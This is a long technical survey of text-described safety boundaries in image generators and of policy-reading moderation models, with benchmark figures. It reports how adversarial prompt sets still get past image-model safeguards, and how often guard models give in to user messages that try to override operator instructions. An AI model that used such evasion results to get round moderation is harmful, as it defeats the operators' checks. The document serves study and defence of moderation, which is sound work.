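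Their program runs Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 50 steps and stops at ten of them to estimate what the finished picture will look like. It passes each blurry preview to the vision-language model with an instruction to name anything inappropriate. The model's answer, for example "Buttocks", becomes the negative prompt until the next stop.

They compared this with a fixed negative prompt on three sets of adversarial prompts. The percentages below are the share of attacks that still succeeded. The CLIP score measures how well pictures match ordinary prompts, and FID measures how much a set of pictures differs statistically from a reference set. The reference was probably Stable Diffusion's own unsteered output, since the row for that output has no FID.

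| Negative prompt | Strength | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | UnlearnDiff | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 95.8% | 96.0% | 69.7% | 0.312 | – |
| Written by the model | 7.5 | 49.5% | 49.7% | 31.0% | 0.312 | 8.0 |
| Fixed | 7.5 | 20.0% | 29.8% | 20.4% | 0.313 | 107.3 |
| Written by the model | 15 | 8.4% | 22.5% | 9.9% | 0.311 | 12.9 |
| Fixed | 15 | 0.0% | 5.3% | 4.9% | 0.296 | 136.1 |
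| Written by the model | 20 | 1.1% | 11.3% | 8.5% | 0.311 | 15.3 |
| Fixed | 20 | 2.5% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.277 | 152.5 |

At the same strength, the fixed text blocked more attacks than the model-written prompt in eight of the nine comparisons, but it also changed ordinary pictures far more. The fairest comparison is between the model-written prompt at strength 15 and the fixed text at 7.5. At those settings, the model-written prompt blocked more attacks on all three sets and kept ordinary pictures much closer to the originals.

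Chang and colleagues' numbers don't support their stronger claim that some model-written setting beats every fixed one on both safety and fidelity. On P4D, the fixed text at strength 20 stopped every attack, while the best model-written result, at strength 25, let 8.6% through. For a service that prioritizes blocking, the fixed text would still be the better choice. It would also be faster, taking about 12 seconds per image instead of 30.

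In the model-written version, a person can edit only the instruction to the vision-language model in advance. The negative prompt is still readable, and a developer could log it, but it doesn't exist until the model writes it, and it applies to one stage of one picture. If the instruction is only to look for "inappropriate" content, what counts depends on the model's training, so the instruction no longer sets the boundary by itself. A developer could recover some control by putting the full safety description into the instruction, although the model might still overlook an item or add one.

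Golan, Nitzan and colleagues (2025), in *VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation*, leave even more of the wording to a model, though for a harmless purpose. To get a picture of a new kind of fruit, a person writes the question "What fruit do you identify in the photo?" A vision-language model answers it by looking at the unfinished picture, and the program adds every answer to the negative prompt, so the person never chooses which fruits to avoid. Lists that a language model wrote in advance, without seeing the unfinished picture, gave less creative results.

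### Which generators still accept negative prompts

Negative prompts have remained usable through at least one major change in model design. Golan and colleagues used them with Stable Diffusion 3.5, which predicts a velocity (the direction in which to move the unfinished image) instead of the noise. The formula is the same, with velocities in place of noise estimates.

Speed has been a bigger obstacle. Developers train fast versions of image models to finish in one to eight steps, and these generally don't support classifier-free guidance. Chen, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized Attention Guidance*, sort several models with downloadable weights:

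| Negative prompts work normally | No normal support |
|---|---|
| SDXL (25 steps) | SDXL-Lightning (8 steps) |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (25 steps) | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo (8 steps) |
| | FLUX Schnell (4 steps) |
| | SANA-Sprint (2 steps) |
| | FLUX Dev (25 steps) |

FLUX Dev lacks support for negative prompts even though it is not especially fast. The list dates from May 2025 and does not cover commercial services. The four-step version of Bria Fibo 2.0 also runs without classifier-free guidance, which suggests that the pattern has continued.

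Simply adding the second estimate to a fast model doesn't work. When a model takes many small steps, the predictions made with the two texts stay similar, and their difference is a usable direction. In a fast model, the predictions become two quite different pictures after one step, and exaggerating the difference between them produces severe visual flaws.

The proposed repairs move the subtraction inside the network, to the output of cross-attention. An earlier method called NASA subtracts a multiple of the negative prompt's output from the ordinary output. On FLUX Schnell this gave broken images even at low strength. Chen and colleagues' method, Normalized Attention Guidance, limits how far the result can move. Suppose that at one position the output is (2, 1) with the user's prompt and (1, 2) with the negative prompt:

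1. The program exaggerates the difference. At a strength of 4, this gives (2, 1) + 4 × (1, −1) = (6, −3).
2. It compares sizes by adding up the absolute values, which gives 9 for the new output and 3 for the original. If the limit is twice the original size, it shrinks the output to (4, −2).
3. It mixes the result with the original. An equal mix gives (3, −0.5).

This works without retraining, and anyone can rewrite the negative prompt because it is ordinary text. Chen and colleagues use it to remove glasses and a tiger from FLUX Schnell images. But they only measured image quality, always with the negative prompt "Low resolution, blurry". They mention content safety as a reason for the work but did not test it, so it is unknown whether a negative prompt listing twenty kinds of harm would work as well as one naming a single object.

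Methods that don't need a second noise estimate are another option for these models. Latent-CLIP's penalty already works on one-step SDXL-Turbo. SAFREE changes only the prompt and the network's internal features, and Yoon and colleagues report good results on Stable Diffusion 3. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) got mixed results with SAFREE in *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*. They made ten images for each I2P prompt and measured the share of prompts that produced at least one unsafe image. SAFREE lowered this share from 78% to 67% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large but raised it from 54% to 61% on FLUX Dev.

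Xue and colleagues argue that in models of this type, harmful meaning may be faint in the text and become clear only as the network combines text and image. A method that corrects the prompt could then miss much of it, though this would not explain why the share went up. Xue's team was also promoting a competing method and had adapted SAFREE to these models themselves, so another team might get better results with SAFREE.

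## What a description removes and what it misses

Most of the evidence on how much a safety description removes comes from I2P, a benchmark that Schramowski and colleagues released with Safe Latent Diffusion. On I2P, the default description cuts the number of images that classifiers flag by about a quarter at the Weak setting and three quarters at Max. These figures warrant caution because the researchers gathered the test prompts using many of the same words that appear in the description.

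### How I2P works

Schramowski and colleagues chose seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. For each category they wrote search phrases, such as "bullying" for harassment and "drug use" for illegal activity. They searched for each phrase in Lexica, a search engine for pictures made with Stable Diffusion, and collected the prompts used to make the top 250 results. After they removed duplicates, 4,703 prompts remained.

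Lexica uses CLIP to compare the search phrase with the pictures, not with the prompts, so a harmlessly worded prompt can enter the benchmark because it produced a violent picture.

To score a generator, the researchers make ten images for each prompt, about 47,000 in all, and run two classifiers on them:

- **Q16** looks for a wide range of inappropriate content. Its training images came with ratings by people in the United States, from 1 ("immoral/blameworthy") to 5 ("moral/praiseworthy"). Q16 learned to flag images with an average rating below 2.5.
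- **NudeNet** looks for nudity, which Q16 handles poorly because its training images contain very little of it. Only exposed genitals count, so other provocative pictures pass.

An image counts as inappropriate if either classifier flags it.

### The first results

In 2022, the researchers tested the default description on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives the share of images that the classifiers flagged:

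| Category | No safeguard | Negative prompt | Weak | Medium | Strong | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 40% | 18% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 9% |
| Harassment | 34% | 16% | 24% | 17% | 13% | 9% |
| Violence | 43% | 24% | 36% | 23% | 17% | 14% |
| Self-harm | 40% | 16% | 27% | 16% | 10% | 7% |
| Sexual | 35% | 12% | 23% | 14% | 9% | 6% |
| Shocking | 52% | 28% | 41% | 30% | 20% | 13% |
| Illegal activity | 34% | 14% | 23% | 14% | 9% | 6% |
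| **All** | **39%** | **18%** | **29%** | **19%** | **13%** | **9%** |

A negative prompt with the same text did about as well as Medium. Strong and Max did better.

Q16 readily flags harmless images, and Schramowski and colleagues estimate that it does so at roughly the rate seen in the Max results. The 9% that remains at Max may therefore be mostly classifier error. If the classifiers catch every inappropriate image but also flag 9% of harmless ones, then a set in which a share r is really inappropriate will have a flagged share of r + 0.09 × (1 − r). The 39% flagged without a safeguard then corresponds to a real share of about 33%, the 18% with a negative prompt to 10%, and the 13% at Strong to 4%. This is a generous reading, since it assumes that Max leaves no inappropriate images.

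The averages also don't show that a few prompts still produce many flagged images despite the safeguard. The researchers estimated the worst result from 25 I2P prompts. Without a safeguard, the classifiers would flag about 96% of the images for the worst prompt, compared with 72% at Strong and 60% at Max. False alarms inflate these numbers too, because choosing the worst prompt selects for prompts on which the classifiers make the most mistakes.

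A separate team, Li, Shen and colleagues (2023), made five images per prompt in *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation* and found that the average share fell from 41% to 20%, close to the original result for Medium. Adding directions trained inside the network to oppose sexual and violent content lowered the share to 16%, so the description had left in some material that the same model could have avoided.

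The harm to ordinary pictures looked small at first. FID (lower is better) rose from 14.43 without guidance to 18.28 at Strong and 18.76 at Max. The CLIP distance between pictures and their prompts barely changed, from 0.75 to 0.76.

Schramowski and colleagues also showed people pairs of pictures made from the same ordinary prompt, one with safety guidance and one without. Three people judged each pair and could prefer either picture or say they were indifferent. They rated the guided picture as equal or better in 62% to 64% of judgements on quality and 59% to 61% on how well it matched the prompt.

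The researchers concluded that people slightly preferred the guided pictures. But the percentages also count people who had no preference, so choosing among the three answers at random would give 67%. The detailed results on quality support the conclusion somewhat better. As the setting got stronger, fewer people were indifferent and more preferred the guided pictures, perhaps because these showed more cheerful things, such as happy pets.

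### One text on eleven models

Brack and colleagues compared eleven models on I2P in three ways: with no safeguard, with the default description as a negative prompt, and with that description in SEGA, which changes only the elements a text affects most. They generated more than 1.5 million images. They did not test Safe Latent Diffusion itself.

The text lowered the share of flagged images on every model, though by very different amounts. Six of the eleven show the range:

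| Model | No safeguard | Negative prompt | SEGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiFusion | 31% | 6% | 4% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 35% | 13% | 9% |
| AltDiffusion | 34% | 12% | 12% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 38% | 16% | 12% |
| Cutesexyrobutts | 51% | 29% | 17% |
| Paella | 55% | 40% | 27% |

With SEGA, the same twenty items left almost seven times as many flagged images on Paella as on MultiFusion. Brack and colleagues credit MultiFusion's stronger text encoder, and the comparison with AltDiffusion supports this explanation. AltDiffusion also adds a new encoder to Stable Diffusion 1.4, but that encoder is only a multilingual version of CLIP, and AltDiffusion's results stayed close to those of the original model. A new encoder alone therefore doesn't explain MultiFusion's low rates.

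Paella's high rate is harder to explain, and Brack and colleagues call it surprising. Paella was trained on the same large web collection as most of the other models. The negative prompt worked better even on Cutesexyrobutts, a version of Stable Diffusion that its makers tuned for sexualised pictures. It cut that model's share of flagged images by 43%, compared with 27% for Paella.

Better language understanding can also make an image generator less safe. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 with five multimodal large language models, which handle language and image generation in one system. The researchers switched off all external safeguards and gave each model 1,184 unsafe prompts. The multimodal models generally produced more unsafe images. On a set of long, descriptive prompts, a classifier flagged as unsafe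 28% and 20% of images from the two Stable Diffusion models, 30% from the safest multimodal model and 61% from the least safe.

This is partly because the diffusion models often failed to interpret the prompt and produced garbled images. In a test with 50 crude and complicated prompts from the web forum 4chan, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced garbled images 80% of the time, while no multimodal model exceeded 5%. The classifier labelled 99.4% of the garbled images as safe. When Leng and colleagues replaced the offensive words with harmless ones, the share of garbled images stayed about the same, so the offensive words did not cause the failures.

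A generator with better language understanding can produce harmful content that a weaker one would garble, but it may also respond better to a description of what to avoid. Nobody has yet measured which effect is larger, since Leng and colleagues tested no safety description and the models in the earlier study date from 2023 or before.

A method could also get a good I2P score by damaging its pictures. Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026) report in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* that Q16 and NudeNet frequently score meaningless noise as safe. The modest rise in FID suggests that Safe Latent Diffusion did not damage pictures on a large scale, but FID was measured on ordinary prompts, where the method has less to remove.

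### The words of the test and the words of the text

The published list of I2P search phrases has 25 entries, although the paper reports 26. Fourteen of them appear word for word in the safety description, including "humiliation", "bodily fluids" and "vandalism". Another five are close variants, such as "sexual acts" and "self-harm". The other six have no clear counterpart: "mocking", "bullying", "threatening", "eating disorder", "shocking" and a phrase about profane subjects.

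The researchers searched for pictures of "suffering", took the prompts behind them, and tested whether a description containing "suffering" would remove it from the resulting images. CLIP probably made the search results match the description more closely, because Lexica used it to find the pictures and Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses it to encode the description. I2P therefore mainly tests the harms that the description names. If the researchers overlooked a kind of harm, it would be missing from both the search terms and the description, and the omission would not worsen the score.

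The category results suggest that the description's effect extends somewhat beyond the words it contains. The description includes all four search phrases for illegal activity, and Strong reduced flagged images in that category by about 74%. It includes only one of the four self-harm phrases ("suicide"), but the reduction was 75%. For violence, it includes three of the four phrases, and the reduction was 60%. Categories with more phrases in the description did not have larger reductions, probably because the model connects related ideas.

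Content further from the list is a harder test. Jing, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *PromptSafe*, measured Safe Latent Diffusion on four categories, one of which, political content, has no counterpart in the default description. They used a different classifier:

| Category | No safeguard | Strong | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% | 56% | 45% |
| Violent | 28% | 13% | 11% |
| Disturbing | 19% | 10% | 6% |
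| Political | 33% | 25% | 26% |

Going from Strong to Max removed more images in every category except political content. The initial drop in political content may have come from images that also showed violence or weapons. The percentages are consistent with a test of 201 images per category, so the difference between 25% and 26% is about two images.

Naming a concept in the description did not guarantee its removal either. The description contains both "sexual" and "nudity", but Max still left 45% of the sexual images, compared with 6% in the original test. The two tests used different prompts and classifiers, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but they show how much the measured effect of the same text depends on the test.

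### Associations nobody wrote down

Some harms come from associations in the training data that an editor might never think to describe. Schramowski and colleagues looked for one such association by prompting Stable Diffusion with phrases like "japanese body" and "nigerian body" for 50 countries. They generated 100 images per country and used NudeNet to count the nude ones.

The prompts did not ask for nudity, and some pictures showed ordinary comparisons of body types, but on average 35% of the pictures contained nudity. For Japan, over 75% did. The training data had a similar pattern. Of the 100 training images closest to "japanese body", about 90% were explicit, compared with an average of 22% across the countries.

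With safety guidance at Strong, the share for Japan fell to 12% and the average to 9.25%. The text removed most of the nudity and narrowed the gap, but countries whose prompts had produced the most nudity still tended to produce more than others. The rank correlation between the countries' results with and without guidance was 0.52, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation.

Including the word "nudity" in the description makes nude pictures rarer without changing whom the model tends to show nude. An editor could try to add that association to the description, but someone would first have to discover it. Filtering the training data helped more on the country prompts than on I2P's sexual prompts. Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose makers had removed sexual material from its training data, produced nude images 12% of the time on the country prompts without guidance and 6% with it.

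Newer generators have biases of their own. Leng and colleagues wrote ten sexual prompts with neutral terms such as "a person" and had two people judge the apparent gender in the pictures. The model Bagel showed women 80% of the time, and Janus Pro showed them 18% of the time. The same description could therefore leave a different bias in each model.

### Exceptions, length and culture

A word list has no good way to express an exception. "Nudity" covers pornography, a Renaissance painting and a medical diagram. "Blood" covers a murder scene and a first-aid lesson, and "suffering" covers much war photography. Lowering the strength setting may leave the painting intact, but it also weakens the push away from everything else on the list.

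Writing the exception into the text would probably not work, because image models handle negation poorly. Li and colleagues give the example of a prompt for a Halloween party with "no violence", where the model may add violence anyway. They wrote 200 prompts that explicitly asked for fair or safe content, including phrases such as "without sexual content". Their classifiers still flagged 43% of the images from the prompts meant to exclude sexual content and 46% from those meant to exclude violence.

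If an editor wrote "nudity, except in medical drawings", the text encoder would process "medical drawings" together with "nudity", so the program might steer away from medical drawings too. This is a prediction based on how the model treats prompts, and a developer could check it with a few dozen images.

A description that defined each harm and listed its exceptions would also exceed the encoder's length limit. CLIP accepts 77 tokens, two of which mark the start and end of the text. The default list contains 25 words and 19 commas, and Hugging Face's version adds "an image showing", which brings it to at least 47 tokens. That leaves room for at most 14 more one-word items with their commas.

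Some items also mean different things in different places. Different countries consider different gestures obscene, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 learned the phrase "obscene gestures" from pictures with English captions.

Q16 adds a similar bias to the scoring because its training ratings came from people in the United States. It would probably pass a picture that offends people in another country but not those raters, and the I2P score would not show that the description had missed it.

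The language of the prompts can also distort a safety test. When Leng and colleagues translated their long unsafe prompts into Chinese, both Stable Diffusion models scored zero for unsafe content because they could not process the prompts and produced damaged or unrelated pictures. The multimodal model Janus processed Chinese well enough to produce unsafe images 18% of the time. Anyone who tested the Stable Diffusion models only in Chinese might wrongly conclude that they needed no safety description.

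### Items that do not belong

A description can also include things it shouldn't. In *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shin, Na and colleagues (2025) list the seventeen terms they used to suppress nudity with Safe Latent Diffusion and SAFREE, the method that alters the user's prompt. Most are expected, such as "Pornography" and "Sexual Intercourse", but the list also contains "Sexual Orientation".

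A system that steers away from the phrase "sexual orientation" to block nudity might also suppress or alter harmless pictures of gay couples, a Pride march or a poster about discrimination. The risk may be greater with SAFREE than with Safe Latent Diffusion, because SAFREE gives each term its own direction, while Safe Latent Diffusion uses one noise estimate for the phrase and sixteen others.

Shin and colleagues did not measure this effect, and their tests could hardly have revealed it. They used only prompts likely to produce harmful images, and measured how often the system avoided nudity or violence and how closely its pictures resembled the original model's. To find out whether the term does damage, someone would have to generate ordinary pictures of gay and straight couples with and without it and compare how the pictures of each group change.

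The same list includes "Erotic Art" and "Seductive". A children's service would probably want both on it, while a museum or a fashion magazine might not. Including them is a policy choice, but the program treats them the same way as "Sexual Orientation", whose inclusion looks like a plain mistake.

### Damage to harmless pictures

Even a well-chosen list can spoil pictures that have nothing to do with it. Later teams measured this with ordinary prompts, mostly captions from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. They include Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, and *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026). In the table, a higher FID and a lower CLIP score are worse:

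| Test of Safe Latent Diffusion | FID without and with guidance | CLIP score without and with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 14.09 → 19.35 | 31.33 → 30.41 |
| Jing and colleagues, Strong | not measured | 26.56 → 25.32 |
| Jing and colleagues, Max | not measured | 26.56 → 24.79 |
| Yousaf and colleagues | 17.23 → 21.85 | 26.5 → 25.5 |
| *Decoupled Safety Control* | 25.04 → 36.47 | 31.38 → 29.28 |

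The teams used different image sets and settings, so only the change within each row is meaningful. Every test showed some damage, and FID always rose more than the original researchers had reported for Strong or Max.

Yousaf and colleagues argue that both measures miss an important kind of error. FID compares whole collections of pictures, and the CLIP score measures only a general likeness between picture and prompt, so a picture of two blue vases can score well when the prompt asked for three yellow ones. The researchers therefore used TIFA, a test with about 4,000 prompts and over 25,000 questions. For each picture, a vision-language model answers questions about the objects, colours, numbers and positions that the prompt specified.

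Safe Latent Diffusion lowered Stable Diffusion 1.4's TIFA score from 76.3 to 73.9, a relative drop of 3.1%, with the largest losses in shapes and actions. On GenEval, a similar test, the share of pictures that correctly showed two requested objects, such as a dog and a bench, fell from 34.9% to 25.8%. Counting improved slightly, from 36.9% to 40.0%.

Most of the competing methods did more harm. Several of them retrain the text encoder, and Yousaf and colleagues found that this moves the encodings of different prompts closer together, so the generator confuses them more easily. One of these, DES, improved FID from 17.23 to 16.23 but lowered the TIFA score by 6.2%. Safe Latent Diffusion leaves the encoder unchanged, so its smaller loss must come from the steering.

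*Decoupled Safety Control* offers an explanation for that loss. In Safe Latent Diffusion, one text determines what to avoid, whether the unfinished image is heading toward it, which way to push and how long to continue. This works when the harmful part is distinct from what the user asked for, but less well for something like an underwear advertisement, where the description also affects the body the user requested. A weak push leaves nudity in the image, but a strong one damages the advertisement.

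The proposed remedy keeps the description but decides at each step, based on the state of the image, whether to push the image away from the described content, push more gently to protect what the prompt asked for, or leave the step alone. Added to Safe Latent Diffusion, it blocked much more nudity on prompts built to evade safeguards and lowered FID from 36.47 to 32.68. But the CLIP score fell further, from 29.28 to 28.65, so the pictures matched their prompts slightly less well.

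### Where the method stands now

Safe Latent Diffusion is now far less effective than other methods at removing nudity alone. Yousaf and colleagues tested it on I2P's sexual prompts, using NudeNet to detect unsafe images. It lowered the share of unsafe images from 34.3% to 20.8%, while three methods that change the model's weights lowered it to between 1.1% and 1.2%. Across the four categories that Jing and colleagues tested, the average share was 22% for Safe Latent Diffusion at its Max setting and 2.4% for their own method, which adds trained vectors to the prompt.

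The methods with better results set boundaries that are narrower or harder to read. Yousaf and colleagues' method, which also reached 1.2%, was trained on 6,911 pairs of prompts about sexual content, so covering another kind of harm would take new data and more training. Jing and colleagues trained a list of numbers for each of their four categories, which nobody can read or edit as text.

A developer could combine the approaches by training a model not to produce the worst material and using an editable text for the rest. Shin and colleagues tested this with DUO, a method that fine-tunes a model on pairs of safe and unsafe images. They compared four versions of the fine-tuned model, from strongly to lightly altered, on prompts designed to produce nudity. Adding Safe Latent Diffusion raised the share of safe images by at most five percentage points and made no difference in one version. Adding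 SAFREE made two of the four versions worse.

They attribute this to the training. A model trained to ignore "nudity" in a prompt also ignores it in a safety description, so the noise estimate made with the description is almost the same as the one made with an empty prompt. That leaves little difference to subtract. Yet the model can still draw nudity when a prompt elicits it in another way.

The results for violence were less negative than the paper's title suggests. Safe Latent Diffusion raised the share of safe images from 19% to 58% on the most lightly altered model, but lowered it from 61% to 56% on the most heavily altered one. The text seems to remain effective as long as training has not changed the model too much.

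Shin and colleagues restored the effect by replacing the words with an encoding computed from harmful images. In the version where the text had made no difference to nudity, the share of safe images rose from 72% to 99%. But this encoding is again a list of numbers rather than words, and each altered model may need its own.

Kil and colleagues let an editor change more of the boundary. They argue that one encoding can't hold the details of many harms, so they divide each broad category into smaller groups. An editor gives each group unsafe keywords, example pictures and a safe replacement, such as "clothed person" for "naked body". Once the image begins to shift towards the category, the program finds the regions that match a group and steers each one towards that group's replacement.

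The paper also replaces the safe-or-unsafe verdict with four labels, one of which marks pictures that no longer relate to the prompt. In its tests, the method removes more than any other training-free method tested. The editor can still add or delete entries, but part of the boundary now consists of pictures, so reading the words is no longer enough to know what the system suppresses.

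## Moderation models that read a written policy

Stable Diffusion's text encoder can read only a few dozen words, and it handles exceptions badly. Language models can read many pages, so a safety description written for them can define its terms, list exceptions and give examples. The earliest method of this kind still used a single sentence to change what a model wrote. Guard models read a whole policy and judge a piece of content against it.

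### Steering a language model with one sentence

Self-debiasing, as Schick and colleagues call their method, compares two probabilities for each possible next word w. The plain one follows the unfinished text alone, and the encouraged one follows the same text with a sentence such as "The following text contains a threat" in front:

Δ(w) = p(w, plain) − p(w, encouraged)

new weight of w = α × p(w, plain)

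α = 1 if Δ(w) is zero or more

α = e^(k × Δ(w)) if Δ(w) is below zero

Here k is the decay constant, which sets how strongly the program penalizes words that the encouragement made more likely. (The paper calls it λ, but Safe Latent Diffusion uses that letter for its threshold.) The program then rescales all the weights so they add up to 1.

Suppose a word has a probability of 0.20 in the plain prediction and 0.30 in the encouraged one. Then Δ is −0.10, and with k = 50 the factor α is e^(−5), or about 0.007. If the encouragement made no other word likelier, the word's final probability is about 0.002. With k = 10, α is 0.37 and the final probability is about 0.08. In their experiments, the researchers kept α at or above 0.01 because some probabilities had become so small that the computer rounded them to zero.

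Language models of the time often handled negation poorly, so asking one directly to avoid threats could fail. Schick and colleagues also point out that people rarely write "the following text is not racist" before a sentence about the weather. This opening therefore makes text related to racism more likely, which shifts the probability of every word. Self-debiasing, by contrast, leaves the relative probabilities unchanged among words that the encouragement did not favour.

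The researchers tested it on GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using 1,225 prompts that tend to make language models produce toxic text. They applied six descriptions at once and based each word's penalty on the description that raised its probability most. Perspective API, the automatic scoring service, flagged each unwanted quality in an average of 39% of the ordinary continuations. This fell to 29% with k = 10, 21% with k = 50 and 18% with k = 100. Banning 403 words instead reduced it to 27%. Human raters read continuations of 100 of the prompts and found the unwanted qualities about half as often with k = 100 as without the method.

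GPT-2 is far weaker than current models, so these figures are mainly of historical interest, but one comparison is still relevant to writing safety descriptions. When the researchers replaced their descriptions with keywords such as "rude" and "violent", the average was 22% even at k = 100, slightly worse than the full descriptions achieved at k = 50. The extra words therefore helped somewhat, even with a model as weak as GPT-2.

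Self-debiasing at k = 10 also failed on one prompt that ended partway through a quoted death threat. GPT-2 completed the threat in exactly the same words as it did without self-debiasing. This is likely because the threatening words were already almost certain, so the encouragement could raise their probability only slightly. A word whose probability rises from 0.95 to 1.00 has a Δ of only −0.05, and at k = 10 it still ends up with a probability of about 92%.

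### A taxonomy in the prompt

Guard models judge a chatbot's output without changing how the chatbot generates it. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) at Meta built an early one from Llama 2, a general language model with 7 billion parameters. The guard model receives a numbered list of prohibited categories with descriptions, a conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's message or the chatbot's answer. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, lists the codes of the violated categories.

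In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the answer is unsafe under the third category, criminal planning.

A model trained on a fixed list of harms could easily learn to recognise those harms and ignore the list. Inan and colleagues tried to prevent this by altering the lists during training. They removed random categories that an example did not violate. In other cases they removed every category the example did violate and changed the correct answer to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers so that the model could not learn to associate a number with a particular harm.

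The training data still came from one taxonomy of six harms. The dataset had 13,997 labelled prompts and responses, a quarter of them held back for testing. A developer can put other categories in the prompt, with or without a few examples of each, and Inan and colleagues report that this worked. But the model was trained on Meta's definitions, and its later versions have not adapted easily to other people's.

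### One post under two policies

The newer guard models accept a policy with no set categories. Imagine a video-game forum with this one:

1. A cheat is software or a modified game file that gives a player an advantage the game does not allow.
2. Posts must not sell, share or explain how to use a cheat.
3. Posts may accuse a named player of cheating.
4. Posts may discuss anything else.

A user writes: "Rook77 was following people through concrete walls in last night's final. Obvious wall hack."

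The forum's software sends the policy and the post to the guard model together. A Mozilla.ai documentation page describes a program that does this for OpenAI's model, *gpt-oss-safeguard*. The program puts the policy in the system message, the part of the input reserved for the operator's instructions, and adds a request to end the reply with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE".

The model first writes out its reasoning. It might note that a wall hack fits the definition of a cheat, that the post neither offers one nor explains how to use it, and that the third sentence permits accusations against named players. The verdict should be "SAFE". The software can then publish the post and store the reasoning, in case a moderator wants to check it.

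After several false accusations, the forum changes the third sentence to "Posts must not accuse a named player of cheating." Nobody retrains the model. Only one of these three posts should get a different verdict:

| Post | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuses Rook77 of using a wall hack | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Offers a wall hack for ten dollars | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Asks how anti-cheat software works | Allowed | Allowed |

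This is how the model should behave, and whether real models do so needs separate testing.

A working policy would usually be longer. LM Studio, a company whose software runs models on a user's own computer, provides a template in *OpenAI gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). The template first defines key terms, then lists what does and does not violate the policy, and ends with examples and their correct labels. The examples help with cases that the rules leave open, such as a post that accuses "a certain player" whom everybody on the forum can identify.

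### What OpenAI's model can do

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes, with about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. Anyone may download, modify and use both models. The larger one fits on a single high-end processor, according to its Hugging Face model card. Developers can choose low, medium or high reasoning effort.

The models are public versions of Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI tool. OpenAI trained the tool by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements on labelling tasks based on written policies. The aim was to teach it to reach a verdict from whatever policy it was given.

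OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which each model received several policies at once. An answer counted as correct only if the model judged the text correctly under every one of them:

| Size | Guard model | General model it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Larger (120b) | 46.3% | 32.5% |
| Smaller (20b) | 43.6% | 32.1% |

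Safety Reasoner did best, with 52.2%. The smaller guard model matched gpt-5-thinking, a much larger general model, which scored 43.2%.

A score of 46% is better than it looks, because a model must be right on every policy at once. OpenAI does not give the number of policies. If there were five, and a model's errors on them were independent, 86% accuracy on each would give a score of 47%, and 80% accuracy would give 33%, about the score of the untrained models. A modest improvement on each policy could therefore explain the whole difference in scores.

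The gaps were indeed smaller on two public test sets. Results on both are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged items that violate the policy) with recall (the share of violations that the model flags). On OpenAI's 2022 moderation data, both guard models scored 82.9%, against 80.4% and 78.7% for the general models they came from. On ToxicChat, a set of real questions to a chatbot, they scored just under 80% and gpt-5-thinking scored 81%.

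OpenAI says that trained classifiers can still do better, especially on complex risks, and that reasoning about every item takes too much time and computing power for a large platform. In some of its own launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of all computation. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers to find the relevant content, and Safety Reasoner then reviews only that content. In other cases the review runs in the background, so the user doesn't have to wait.

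Screening items with a small classifier first saves money but somewhat weakens the written policy's authority. If the classifier misses an item, the item never reaches the model that reads the policy, so rewording the policy can't change the outcome. The boundary then depends on the classifier as well as the policy.

OpenAI warns that the model's reasoning can contain made-up material, including rules that are not in the policy. A moderator who wants to know why the model blocked a post should therefore compare its reasoning with the policy's text. In the model card, OpenAI also advises against showing the raw reasoning to general users, so a service would have to write separate explanations for them.

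A post can also contain instructions, such as a request to ignore the policy. OpenAI tested something similar with user messages that tried to make the model say "access granted" against the operator's orders. The larger guard model resisted in 73% of cases and the smaller one in 51%, compared with 78% and 64% for the general models they came from. The tests used ordinary chat, which the guard models aren't meant for, but a forum that moderates hostile users would want to run its own tests.

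### Guard models in 2026

Several teams have since tried to reduce the computation that policy-reading models need. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi et al., 2026) turns the policy into a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this text describe any form of deliberate physical harm?" Its model has only 3 billion parameters, accepts images as well as text, and writes no reasoning. The program compares the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no" as its next word and converts them into a score between 0 and 1. By default, a score of 0.5 or higher counts as a violation.

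Shieldstral was trained on the same content with different questions so that it would attend to the question. For example, a text about setting a house on fire with people asleep inside is paired with a "yes" to a question about physical violence and a "no" to a question about a closely related harm. On a test built in a similar way from new categories, Shieldstral had an F1 score of 91.3%. The 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard had 94.1%, but it writes a long chain of reasoning before each answer.

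Other models let the developer choose how much they reason. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a small model that takes a free-form policy and can run with reasoning on or off. *SingGuard* (2026), from Ant Group's AI Security Lab, has a mode that gives a quick verdict first and continues only if it is not confident enough. In its slow mode, the model marks each rule in turn as broken, not broken or not applicable, and calls the content safe only when no rule applies.

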